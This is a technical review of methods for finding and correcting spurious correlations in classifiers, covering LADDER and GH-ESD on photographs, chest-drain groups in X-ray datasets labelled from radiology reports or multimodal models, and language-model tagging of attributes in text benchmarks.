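UrbanCars has two spurious attributes, so it tests whether several heads can correct several problems at once. Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER with Whac-A-Mole, which uses data augmentation designed for spurious attributes known in advance. They report how far accuracy on unusual combinations falls below mean accuracy. The table shows the mean minus each gap, so every column is an accuracy in per cent.

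| Method | Mean | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.4 | 81.1 | 85.2 | 27.2 |
| Whac-A-Mole | 95.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| LADDER | 92.2 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 |

Of the methods compared, LADDER loses the least accuracy on unusual combinations, at most 3.8 points. Ghosh and colleagues describe this smaller drop as higher accuracy, but Whac-A-Mole is more accurate in every column. On the hardest images, LADDER is 61 points above ordinary training and within a point of Whac-A-Mole, even though no one named the two attributes for it.

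### Results on medical images

LADDER's lead is largest on the medical datasets, where it beats DFR by 5.7 points on NIH, 5.2 on RSNA and 14.4 on VinDr. Class balancing alone performs far worse than LADDER on these datasets.

But on these datasets, "worst-group accuracy" means the accuracy on only one fixed group, either patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain or patients who have cancer or another abnormality but no calcifications. Everyone in that group has the condition, so a classifier can improve its score by reporting the condition more often, even if it also raises more false alarms.

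The VinDr results leave this possibility open. Accuracy on the group rose from 45.6% to 82.5%, while the AUROC fell from 86.9% to 86.2%. The AUROC measures how reliably a classifier ranks patients with the condition above those without it, whatever the cutoff for a positive result. LADDER did not improve this overall ranking, so some of its gain may come from a lower cutoff. CRT should also lower the cutoff, because it balances a rare condition against a common one, but its accuracy on the group reached only 63.3%. That suggests LADDER did more than lower the cutoff, but working out how much more would require the false-alarm rates in each group.

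The RSNA result also rests on few patients. The dataset has 486 patients with cancer, and the test set is a tenth of the data, so it should contain about 49 of them. Each accounts for at least two points, so LADDER's 4.1-point lead over group DRO amounts to about two patients, or fewer once those with calcifications are excluded. Nearly all the medical results have a stated spread of 0.0 over three runs, which is not a realistic measure of uncertainty for groups this small.

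### Where the sentences come from

For photographs, LADDER uses captions that BLIP generates. The NIH X-rays come without written reports, so Ghosh and colleagues take sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a separate collection of X-rays and radiologists' reports on other patients. This works because LADDER only requires a sentence that fits the overall difference between correctly and incorrectly classified images. If "chest tube in place" appears anywhere in the collection, the method can retrieve it.

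The tags cannot come from these reports, because a report about one patient does not show whether another patient has a drain. LADDER gets them from CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on chest X-rays, so tagging errors can still affect it. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) instead assumes that each medical image has its own report or metadata, and uses both the image and this added information to look for failures.

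The mammogram sentences, such as "there is calcification in the right breast", come from templates rather than real reports. Researchers wrote the templates with a radiologist and filled them in with labelled findings from VinDr. The templates cover only about ten kinds of findings, including calcification, the known spurious attribute. This makes the description step much easier than it would be with ordinary hospital reports. An attribute outside the list, such as a mark left by a particular scanner, could not appear in any retrieved sentence.

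Ghosh and colleagues also tried LADDER without an existing collection of text. The multimodal model LLaVA described the correctly classified photographs, and two models trained for radiology, CheXagent and RaDialog, wrote reports for the X-rays. On photographs, the generated descriptions gave results similar to those with captions. On X-rays, real reports gave better hypotheses and higher worst-group accuracy than generated ones.

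They take this as evidence that domain-specific reports matter, but the reason may be more specific. The prompt for generated reports asked for findings "like consolidation, effusion, cardiomegaly, pneumonia, or pneumothorax" and did not mention tubes or other devices, so the reports may often have left out the drain. With generated text, the language model also sees only descriptions of correctly classified images, and there is no subtraction step to remove what these share with descriptions of the errors. Better prompts and descriptions of the errors might close part of the gap.

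### How much do the captioner and language model matter?

In Ghosh and colleagues' table, LADDER's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% with BLIP captions and 93.1% with GPT-4o captions, although their text gives 94.5% for GPT-4o. BLIP-2 did about as well as BLIP, and ClipCap did worst. Ghosh and colleagues call GPT-4o indispensable where accuracy is critical, but the 1.7-point difference in their table is close to the standard deviation that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found between runs of the same method.

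A small effect from caption quality is also to be expected, because captions affect retraining only through the hypotheses, and any captioner that mentions lakes and forests leads to nearly the same hypotheses. Caption quality should matter more for attributes that a weak captioner omits, but these benchmarks do not test such attributes.

The choice of language model made little difference on photographs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all linked waterbirds to oceans and boats, and landbirds to bamboo forests. The resulting worst-group accuracies were nearly identical. On medical images, GPT-4o and Gemini did better than the other two. The language model is cheap to use because LADDER sends one prompt per analysis. A full set of hypotheses for six datasets cost between $0.05 and $2.51, depending on the model.

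### Models that look at the images

Newer systems use multimodal models to write the hypotheses, to tag the images or both. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) generates visual attributes suited to the task and uses them to find groups of images with many errors. GH-ESD, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses whole sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It is mainly for object detection, where a model locates each object in a picture, but it also works on Waterbirds and CelebA.

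GH-ESD gets hypotheses from two sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests likely difficulties from a description of the task alone, and a second set comes from captions of parts of the images. Qwen2.5-VL then answers whether each hypothesis fits each object. The score compares the model's logits for the words "yes" and "no":

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

This solves the problem with LADDER's cutoff. The score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", so 0.5 is a meaningful cutoff for dividing the images. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

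Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the hypotheses on a benchmark of object-detection failures defined by three computer vision researchers. For each failure, they measured the share of the ten best-matching objects that belonged to it. The share was 62% with hypotheses from the task description, 21% with hypotheses from captions and 73% with both. In this test, the language model's general knowledge contributed far more than the captions. The benchmark may favour general knowledge, though, because many of its failures are familiar difficulties such as partly hidden objects. A spurious attribute peculiar to one dataset would be harder to guess without reading about the data.

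On Waterbirds and CelebA, all ten of the best-matching images belonged to the right group. However, the Waterbirds prompt described how the dataset's makers had cut out birds and placed them on different backgrounds, which nearly reveals the spurious attribute. The prompt for NICO++ listed all six of its contexts. LADDER's prompts contain no such hints, so the comparison between the two systems is uneven.

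The choice of tagger mattered much more than the choice of language model. The table gives the same measure on NICO++, in per cent.

| Step | Model | Right group among the ten best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Writing hypotheses | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 |
| Writing hypotheses | GPT-4o | 68 |
| Writing hypotheses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67 |
| Tagging | SigLIP | 51 |
| Tagging | Qwen2.5-VL | 69 |
| Tagging | GPT-4o | 71 |

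Like CLIP, SigLIP compares vectors, and it takes 0.1 seconds per 1,000 images once it has computed them. Qwen2.5-VL takes 10 seconds on one processor, and GPT-4o takes five minutes. Even GPT-4o would tag CelebA's training set in less than a day, so using a better tagger is practical for most datasets.

Better hypotheses and tags did not clearly improve results after retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared GH-ESD with LADDER and with two clustering methods, Domino and FACTS. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

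| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 88.9 ± 2.8 | 60.0 ± 1.1 |
| Domino | 89.8 ± 2.2 | 82.7 ± 0.2 |
| LADDER | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 87.8 ± 1.5 |
| GH-ESD | 90.4 ± 1.7 | 88.2 ± 0.4 |

On Waterbirds, all four methods score within 1.5 points of each other, and Domino does as well as LADDER without using hypotheses from a language model. On CelebA, the two systems that use a language model beat the other two by at least five points. LADDER used its own set of heads, while the other three methods shared a simpler repair with a single head, so only the comparison among those three isolates the effect of how each method finds errors.

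## Can radiology reports supply labels for hidden patient groups?

Most hospital X-rays come with a radiologist's written description of the image. LADDER searches these reports for hypotheses, but it tags the images with a vision-language model. A more direct way to get group labels is to read each patient's report and record whether it mentions the attribute that defines the group. This costs far less than having a radiologist look at every image again, but it works only if the reports mention what the images show.

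### Patients with and without a chest drain

A class in a medical imaging dataset often mixes patients whose images look quite different. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a class contains unlabelled subsets and a good overall result hides a poor result on one of them.

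Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that LADDER also used. Chest drains treat the condition, so they appear in an image only after someone has diagnosed it. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images show a drain. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting drains and still miss untreated patients. A missed diagnosis can be fatal for these patients, whereas a treated pneumothorax is usually harmless.

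A radiologist who reviewed the errors of a publicly available network noticed that many of the patients whose pneumothorax it missed had no drain. Labelling the drains in the test set confirmed this. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without, compared with 0.87 overall.

Wrong class labels may explain part of this gap. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked 50 images labelled as pneumothorax. The label was right for 90% of them, but for only 60% of those without a drain. If the network scored the wrongly labelled images like any other healthy ones, its AUROC on them would be 0.5. Its AUROC on real untreated cases would then be 0.95, because 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the gap would disappear. This is an extreme case, since the 60% probably comes from only about ten images. Retraining that gives more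 weight to the group without drains would also give more weight to its wrong labels.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, used a dataset with more reliable class labels, because radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. They trained linear classifiers on the features of eight large pretrained image models, six of them medical. The classifiers detected 84% to 97% of small pneumothoraces when there was a chest tube, but only 44% to 58% when there wasn't. Whether the second result is better than guessing depends on how many healthy patients the classifiers also flagged, though Li, Dapamede and colleagues say it is not.

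Although all the outlines were poor, seven of the same eight models outlined the pneumothorax slightly better on images without a tube, so those cases were not simply harder to see. Training the whole network raised detection on images without a tube from 50% to 72% for one model and from 48% to 59% for another, but made no significant difference for the other six.

Some hidden groups are defined by severity or subtype rather than by a spurious attribute. In work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Reports often contain words such as "subtle" or "mildly displaced", so the same approach could supply labels for these groups.

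### How a report becomes a group label

The simplest labelers search the text for listed phrases. The best known is the CheXpert labeler, which covers 13 kinds of finding. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *German CheXpert Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Labeler*, adapted it to German reports. Their version works in three steps:

1. **Find mentions.** Search the report for phrases that belong to a finding, such as "pneumothorax".
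2. **Classify each mention.** Check the words just before and after it. A phrase such as "can be excluded" makes the mention negative, and "unlikely" makes it uncertain. Without such a phrase, it counts as positive.
3. **Combine the mentions.** One positive mention makes the finding positive. Otherwise one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and if all mentions are negative, so is the finding.

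The result for the attribute and the known class then give the group, such as "pneumothorax, no drain".

The phrase list has to fit the attribute. CheXpert's "support devices" category is too broad to identify chest drains because it also covers pacemakers and feeding tubes. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a list of terms compiled with radiologists, including "chest tube", "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube".

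The table shows how well the German labeler matched a radiologist's reading of 900 reports. The figures are F1 scores, with a maximum of 1.

| Finding | Finding mentions | Recognizing negation | Recognizing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.353 |
| Support devices | 0.939 | 0.842 | – |
| Fracture | 0.838 | 0.713 | – |

Pneumothorax is easy to label because radiologists nearly always use the same word for it. Devices have more names, and the labeler missed about a quarter of the reports that ruled a device out. Rules also miss less obvious negations. If "removed" is not on the list of negation words, the rules label "chest tube removed" as showing that a chest tube is present.

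Wollek and colleagues also compared the labeler's output with radiologists' image-based labels in a separate pneumothorax dataset. The labeler had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 99.1%, or about 50 wrong labels among 6,434 images. Yet a classifier trained on its labels reached an AUROC of only 0.858, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the radiologists' labels. Chance differences between training runs may have contributed, since this is a large loss for so few errors.

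Neural labelers learn from example reports instead of following written rules. In *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (2023), a classifier trained on a neural labeler's output reached an AUROC of 0.939, about the same as one trained on manual labels.

A language model can label reports without a phrase list or training examples. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) had GPT-5.4 read 24,434 chest CT reports and decide whether each mentioned 18 kinds of abnormality. Its answers agreed with the dataset's existing labels 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed the nearly 16,000 labels where the two disagreed and found clinically meaningful errors in the existing labels, so the model was right in some of these cases.

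### What the report leaves out

Even a perfect reading of a report cannot recover what the radiologist did not write. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared labels from reports with labels from images for 500 chest X-ray studies. One radiologist labelled the reports without seeing the images, and five others labelled the images without seeing the reports. Across eight categories, the average F1 score between the two sets of labels ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, depending on how uncertain labels are counted.

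Report and image labels agreed best on support devices, with an F1 score of 0.863. But of the 261 studies with a visible device, 53 had a report label that omitted it. Even a labeler that read every report perfectly would therefore miss the device in about a fifth of these studies. Conversely, 13 reports mentioned a device that the image readers did not see.

Errors at this rate would put many treated patients in the group labeled untreated. If 800 of 1,000 pneumothorax images show a drain and the reports omit a fifth of those drains, 160 treated patients would join the 200 untreated ones and make up 44% of the group. Reports on pneumothorax patients may mention drains more reliably than reports in general mention devices, but omissions would have to be much rarer for the group to contain few treated patients.

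Jain and colleagues asked a radiologist to explain the disagreements. The explanations show how reports differ from a list of everything in the image:

- **Findings that seem unimportant.** An enlarged heart is so common in intensive care that a radiologist may not mention it.
- **Comparison with earlier images.** A report of "decreased" fluid in the lungs reflects knowledge of a previous X-ray. Someone who sees only the new image may find no fluid at all.
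- **The section of the report.** Jain and colleagues used only the impression, a short summary at the end. Some observations appear only in the longer findings section.
- **Uncertainty and mistakes.** Radiologists set different thresholds for calling a finding present, and sometimes a report is wrong.

Labels for support devices depend heavily on which section of the report they come from. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), annotators marked devices as present in 18% of impressions and 32% of findings sections from the same 735 studies. Readers of the images also disagreed, with one seeing devices in 24% of them and another in 49%. The readers must have applied different definitions, so labels that a person assigns from the images are not automatically true group labels.

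Comparisons with earlier images are a particular problem for drains, because a patient with a drain often has an X-ray every day. Oakden-Rayner gives the example of a report that states only that nothing has changed since the previous image. In ChestX-ray14, 84% of the images come from patients with more than one study. A labeler could carry the drain forward from an earlier report, but it would then have to determine when the drain was removed.

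Some words also have two meanings. The ChestX-ray14 labels for emphysema, a lung disease, were right for only 14% of the images Oakden-Rayner checked. Most of the mislabeled images showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin.

VisualCheXbert is a language model trained to predict what is in an X-ray from the text of its report. Jain and colleagues first trained an image classifier on one hospital's X-rays and ran it on another's. They then trained the language model to predict the classifier's output from the report alone. The model can then learn, for example, that certain reports usually go with an enlarged heart that they don't mention. Its average F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the rule-based labeler.

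For support devices, however, it rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, which is within the margin of error. The approach also has a particular risk for group labels, because it fills gaps with whatever usually accompanies the text, and minority-group patients are those for whom the usual pairing is wrong.

### Few studies retrain on these groups

Researchers have used report-derived labels mostly to measure a classifier's failures. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* used keywords to find several groups of patients. Clinicians reviewed 150 studies for each group and found that the keywords had high precision, but the keywords may have missed some patients. The researchers could not use keywords to find patients with sternotomy wires (wires that hold the breastbone together after surgery).

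Few studies take group labels from radiology reports and then retrain the classifier for worst-group accuracy. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) comes close. It describes a system trained to detect both pneumothorax and chest tubes using labels from the reports, and it reports comparable pneumothorax results with and without tubes. But the study did not use the labels to balance groups, and one of its datasets contains only 39 pneumothorax cases without a tube, too few to rule out a sizeable performance gap.

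Retraining itself can work when the spurious attribute is a medical device. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) found that group DRO improved results for the minority groups on two medical datasets, one of which had such an attribute. The main uncertainty is therefore whether labels from radiology reports are good enough.

Reports can also supply labels for training an image tagger, which can then tag images that have no reports. *Beyond Distribution Shift* extracted drain labels from the reports in MIMIC-CXR, trained a network to recognize drains in the matching images, and ran it on ChestX-ray14. The resulting tags closely reproduced the gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. Occasional omissions from the reports may do less harm here, because the network learns what a drain looks like from many examples and can then recognize one that a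 report left out.

### Tagging the X-ray itself

Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4V, a multimodal model from OpenAI, instead of the reports to tag 2,400 images from ChestX-ray14. They call the result CXR-Drain. In the prompt, they explained where a drain enters the chest and which way it points, asked the model to describe any visible tubes, and ended with a yes-or-no question. They then applied PfR, which runs group DRO on the tags, to a linear classifier on the features of MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP.

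Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.8% with ordinary training to 68.6%, compared with 56.5% for JTT and 60.2% for the best of the other methods. Average accuracy hardly changed, going from 76.1% to 76.7%.

The gain is large, but the same GPT-4V tags define both the training groups and the test groups, and PfR is the only method in the comparison that used the tags during training. If GPT-4V mistook other tubes for drains, PfR would learn to do well on groups defined by that mistake, and its test score would rise. The result shows that PfR evened out accuracy across GPT-4V's groups, but not that the classifier became better at finding untreated patients.

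Setlur and colleagues take the poor worst-group accuracy of ordinary training as evidence that GPT-4V can identify drains, but any tag related to image difficulty would also produce low worst-group accuracy. They also report that the worst group was not the smallest. This is surprising because most pneumothorax patients in the full collection have a drain, so those without one should form a small and difficult group. The way they selected the 2,400 images or wrong tags could explain this result.

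Someone could check the tags against the 3,500 drain labels that *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023) provides for the same collection. People without medical training made these labels, and a detector trained on them agreed well with expert labels. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students learned to recognize drains from published examples and labelled drains in 300 pneumothorax images. Checking a few hundred tags therefore does not require a radiologist.

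Recent tests give little reason to trust such tags without checking them. Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on ChestX-ray14 in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*. On 432 images with pneumothorax, Lingshu detected 67% and MedGemma 38%. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none and confidently described healthy lungs. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times as large detected only 4%.

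These figures measure how well the models identify the class, and a model can be poor at that but good at identifying the attribute, as CLIP is on Waterbirds. Kale and Bajwa also asked the models about drains in 150 of the positive images. MedGemma reported a drain in 54.0% of them and Qwen2.5-VL in 52.7%. Qwen2.5-VL never reported a pneumothorax, yet it often reported the device that treats one. But if 80% of these images showed a drain, as in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set, both models missed at least about a third of the drains.

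Other devices can be even harder. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compared multimodal models with intensive care doctors at assessing catheters placed in large veins. The models classified the catheter's access with a balanced accuracy (the average of each class's accuracy) of 54% on good-quality images and 52% on poor ones, while the doctors reached 95% and 96%.

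### Using only the confident tags

A tagger trained on hand-labelled drains also gives each image a score, so researchers can leave out images whose labels are uncertain. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained one for CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.84 on a test of only 60 images. They kept only images whose scores were in roughly the top or bottom tenth, which still left enough images because the collection is so large.

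The next experiment used a training set built so that 75% of pneumothorax patients had a drain and 75% of the others did not. An ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together, but only 0.23 where they did not. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the classifier usually ranked patients with a drain but no pneumothorax above pneumothorax patients without a drain.

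Instead of retraining, Kina and Petersen corrected the classifier's output separately for patients with and without a drain. Let $r$ be the predicted probability of pneumothorax and $\pi_g$ the share of patients in drain group $g$ who have it. To remove the effect of the different shares, one can convert $r$ to odds and divide by the group's own odds:

$$\frac{r'}{1 - r'} = \frac{r}{1 - r} \cdot \frac{1 - \pi_g}{\pi_g}$$

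Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a pneumothorax. A prediction of 75% for a patient with a drain and a prediction of 25% for a patient without one both become 50% after correction, because neither adds information beyond whether the patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen made this correction by fitting a curve for each group on validation data, weighted so that both classes counted equally.

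The AUROC became 0.73 on both kinds of test image. The harmonic mean of the two AUROCs rose from 0.37 to 0.73, compared with 0.56 for DFR. The drain had inflated the earlier AUROC of 0.995, so the fall to 0.73 is not a real loss. A classifier retrained with group DRO or DFR needs drain tags only during training, but this method needs one for every new patient, so tagging errors would directly affect individual diagnoses.

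### Calibrating tags on a small labelled set

CAPRA, a method that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Metadata*, keeps the uncertain images but gives their tags less weight. It predicts attributes such as age, sex and image quality from the image, then uses a small hand-labelled set to correct the predictions:

1. Train a tagger for each attribute and turn its outputs into probabilities.
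2. Adjust the probabilities so that they match how often the tagger is right on the labelled set. This includes its typical confusions, such as mistaking one age band for the next.
3. Give each tag a reliability between 0 and 1. For an attribute with two values, a 50–50 prediction has a reliability of 0, a 90% prediction 0.53 and a 99% prediction 0.92.
4. Give more weight to attributes that the tagger predicts well and on which the classifier's accuracy varies most.
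5. Pass the results to a method such as group DRO, JTT or DFR.

Li, Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five methods on three datasets, and worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases, by about one to 18 points. On a dataset of eye photographs, most of the benefit came from labelling between 2% and 5% of the data.

The exception was DFR on CheXpert. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the groups came from sex, age and X-ray view, so the experiment gives no evidence about drains. The table shows the CheXpert results in per cent. DPE combines many diverse classifiers, and GSR reweights individual examples while retraining the last layer.

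| Method | Worst group, alone | Worst group, with CAPRA | Balanced accuracy, alone | Balanced accuracy, with CAPRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, inferred groups | 48.1 | 61.4 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
| JTT | 61.5 | 66.9 | 81.0 | 78.6 |
| GSR | 66.2 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| DPE | 69.6 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| DFR | 77.7 | 74.5 | 89.5 | 81.0 |

CAPRA improved the weakest method most and made the strongest, DFR, worse. DFR without CAPRA had the best worst-group and balanced accuracy, so on this dataset a developer would have done better without the inferred attributes. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that DFR had already captured the main differences between groups, so CAPRA could add little. That would explain little or no gain, but not a loss of 8.5 points in balanced accuracy. The worst-group figures also leave out groups below a minimum size, so they may exclude the rarest patients.

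## Can language models label spurious attributes in text?

Text classification avoids the problem of incomplete descriptions, such as a radiology report that omits a drain visible in the image, because the tagger reads the same comment or review as the classifier. Whether tagging requires a language model depends on the attribute. A simple search finds every sentence that contains "never", but deciding whether "black" in a comment describes people or a car requires context. Deciding whether a review is about food requires interpretation, since a complaint about a Thai steak may not contain the word "food".

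### Words that a search can find

The spurious attribute in MultiNLI is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Sagawa and colleagues assigned the group labels by searching for these words. Repeating the search gives the true group labels, so a language model can at best match them.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured how many errors language models make on such patterns. They wrote ten test patterns that a line of code can check exactly, then asked three models whether each pattern was present in 99 examples. The table shows the models' percentage agreement with the code.

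| Type of pattern | Qwen3-32B | Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keyword or punctuation mark | 99.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| A whole word or part of one | 96.0 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| A count, such as more than two commas | 99.0 | 90.9 | 80.3 |
| Combined or negated conditions | 84.8 | 71.4 | 58.2 |

A language model is more useful for writing the search than for carrying it out. UNMASK works as follows:

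1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their class labels and proposes superficial patterns, each with a line of code that detects it.
2. Qwen3-32B checks whether the code fits the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with one class in two separate parts of the data.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. The pattern stays on the list if its removal makes the classifier less confident in the associated class.
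5. The code tags the training set, and DFR refits the last layer on balanced groups.

On CivilComments, this process reduced 1,695 candidate patterns to ten. Six of the ten search for identity words, and together they cover all eight of the benchmark's identities except male and female. The next table compares ways of choosing the patterns by the worst-group accuracy of BERT, a language model that researchers often train as a text classifier.

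| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 ± 1.3 |
| Ten single words chosen by word statistics | 64.8 ± 6.9 |
| Single words that also pass the statistical tests | 68.2 ± 0.9 |
| The language model's patterns without the tests | 65.1 ± 4.2 |
| Full UNMASK pipeline | 71.8 ± 1.9 |

The ten words chosen by statistics were all insults, which are common in toxic comments because they help make a comment toxic. The language model did better because it proposed religions and ethnic groups as categories. But one of its ten patterns also matches insults such as "idiot". With a different retraining method, the single words did better than the language model's patterns, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

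Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that their UNMASK groups match hand-labelled ones, for which Kirichenko and colleagues reported 70.1% worst-group accuracy with DFR. The two results come from different experiments, in which hand labels raised worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points and UNMASK's groups raised it by 12.9 from a higher starting point. On MultiNLI, refitting BERT's last layer on UNMASK's groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, although retraining the whole network raised it to 68.6%.

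No search can determine whether a word should influence the classifier. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) notes that "not" may be a genuine sign of contradiction. It also shows that balancing single words does not balance combinations of words. Suppose the training data consist of "very good" and "not bad" as positive examples, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative ones. Each word appears equally often in both classes, yet a classifier can memorize the four pairs and then misread "not very good".

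### Mentions of religion, race and gender

The identity labels in CivilComments record how people read a comment. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), annotators answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" Each identity's score is the share of annotators who named it. *WILDS* (2020) uses the majority vote to define the benchmark's groups.

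Word lists still come close to these labels. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) compiled about 15,000 terms for religion, sexuality and gender identity, and race and nationality. Exact matching reached an F1 score of 91.1% against the human labels on CivilComments, and a trained entity recognizer reached 91.9%. Filters meant to exclude other meanings, such as "black" as a colour, lowered the overall score because they also rejected real mentions. The test somewhat favoured the word list because it accepted only annotations that matched an entry in the list.

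Setlur and colleagues used Llama 2 instead, asking it one question each about religion, race and gender. For religion, they asked whether the comment refers to Muslims, Christians or other religions, and requested a one-word answer or "NA". The table gives Llama 2's percentage accuracy without any training on the benchmarks.

| What Llama 2 predicts | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
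|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 59.3 | 85.8 | 76.5 | 84.8 |
| Attribute | 86.7 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 96.2 |

Language models can predict the spurious attribute more easily than the class, as CLIP can with the Waterbirds backgrounds. Among Pythia language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models had a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy when predicting the attribute, but not when predicting the class.

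These figures do not show that a language model tags identities better than a word list. Setlur and colleagues did not test a word list, and Klu and Sethi report F1 scores, a different measure, for different categories. Both approaches seem to make errors on several per cent of comments. A sensible compromise would be to search for identity words first and give a language model only the ambiguous matches, such as "black" and "white".

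### Retraining on Llama 2's tags

PfR then runs group DRO on the tags. For text, Setlur and colleagues first trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the task. PfR trains a linear classifier on RoBERTa's features for the same task. The results are in per cent.

| Method | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.4 | 92.4 | 67.3 | 87.7 |
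| JTT | 72.7 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 86.7 |
| PfR | 77.8 | 88.7 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 80.2 | 86.5 | 81.5 | 84.4 |

PfR improves worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 16 points on CivilComments and 14 on MultiNLI. Training with true group labels does better than PfR by 2.4 points on CivilComments and by only 0.3 on MultiNLI, though PfR has the higher average accuracy on CivilComments.

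The CivilComments figures are not comparable with UNMASK's. Group DRO with true labels reaches 80.2% here but only 69.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, probably because the test groups differ. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes an experiment that trains and tests on the coarse version, where averaging across identities can hide a poor result for one of them.

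The small loss on MultiNLI is surprising given the group sizes. If Llama 2's average error rate of 3.8% applied to entailed pairs without a negation word, about 2,560 of them would be wrongly added to the 1,521 that have one, and would make up most of the inferred minority group. The loss may be small because many of the wrongly tagged pairs contain other negations, such as "not" or "don't", which mislead the classifier in the same way.

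Putting labelled examples in the prompt did not work as a substitute for retraining. Setlur and colleagues gave the language model 128 examples of each task and asked it to predict the class. Its average accuracy improved, but its worst-group accuracy hardly changed on CivilComments and fell on MultiNLI.

### Concepts that need interpretation

A review can discuss food through any of thousands of dishes, so a short list of words cannot cover the concept. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to tag such concepts. They studied four review datasets and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

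1. ChatGPT lists the concepts in each text.
2. The researchers choose two or three frequent concepts per dataset that should not affect the class, such as food, price and service for restaurant reviews on Yelp.
3. ChatGPT reads an instruction and five examples, then tags each text with the chosen concepts.
4. It repeats the tagging, and the researchers keep only the tags on which both runs agree.

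One of the datasets, CeBaB, already has human labels for its concepts. ChatGPT matched the labels for "service" 90.4% of the time, nearly as often as five human annotators agreed with one another (92.9% on average). The repeated run removes random errors, but not mistakes that ChatGPT makes both times.

To measure how much a classifier relies on a concept, let $\Delta_1$ be its accuracy on positive texts with the concept minus its accuracy on positive texts without it, and let $\Delta_0$ be the same difference for negative texts. With two classes, the bias is

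$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0$$

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95% of positive reviews that discuss food and 90% of those that don't, but 85% of negative reviews that discuss food and 92% of those that don't. Then $\Delta_1$ is 5 points, $\Delta_0$ is −7 and the bias is 12, so mentions of food push predictions towards "positive".

This measure uses the same four group accuracies as worst-group accuracy, but it is zero if the classifier does equally badly on all four groups. It can also be large when the classifier ignores the concept, for instance if happy customers who discuss style write clearer praise than those who don't.

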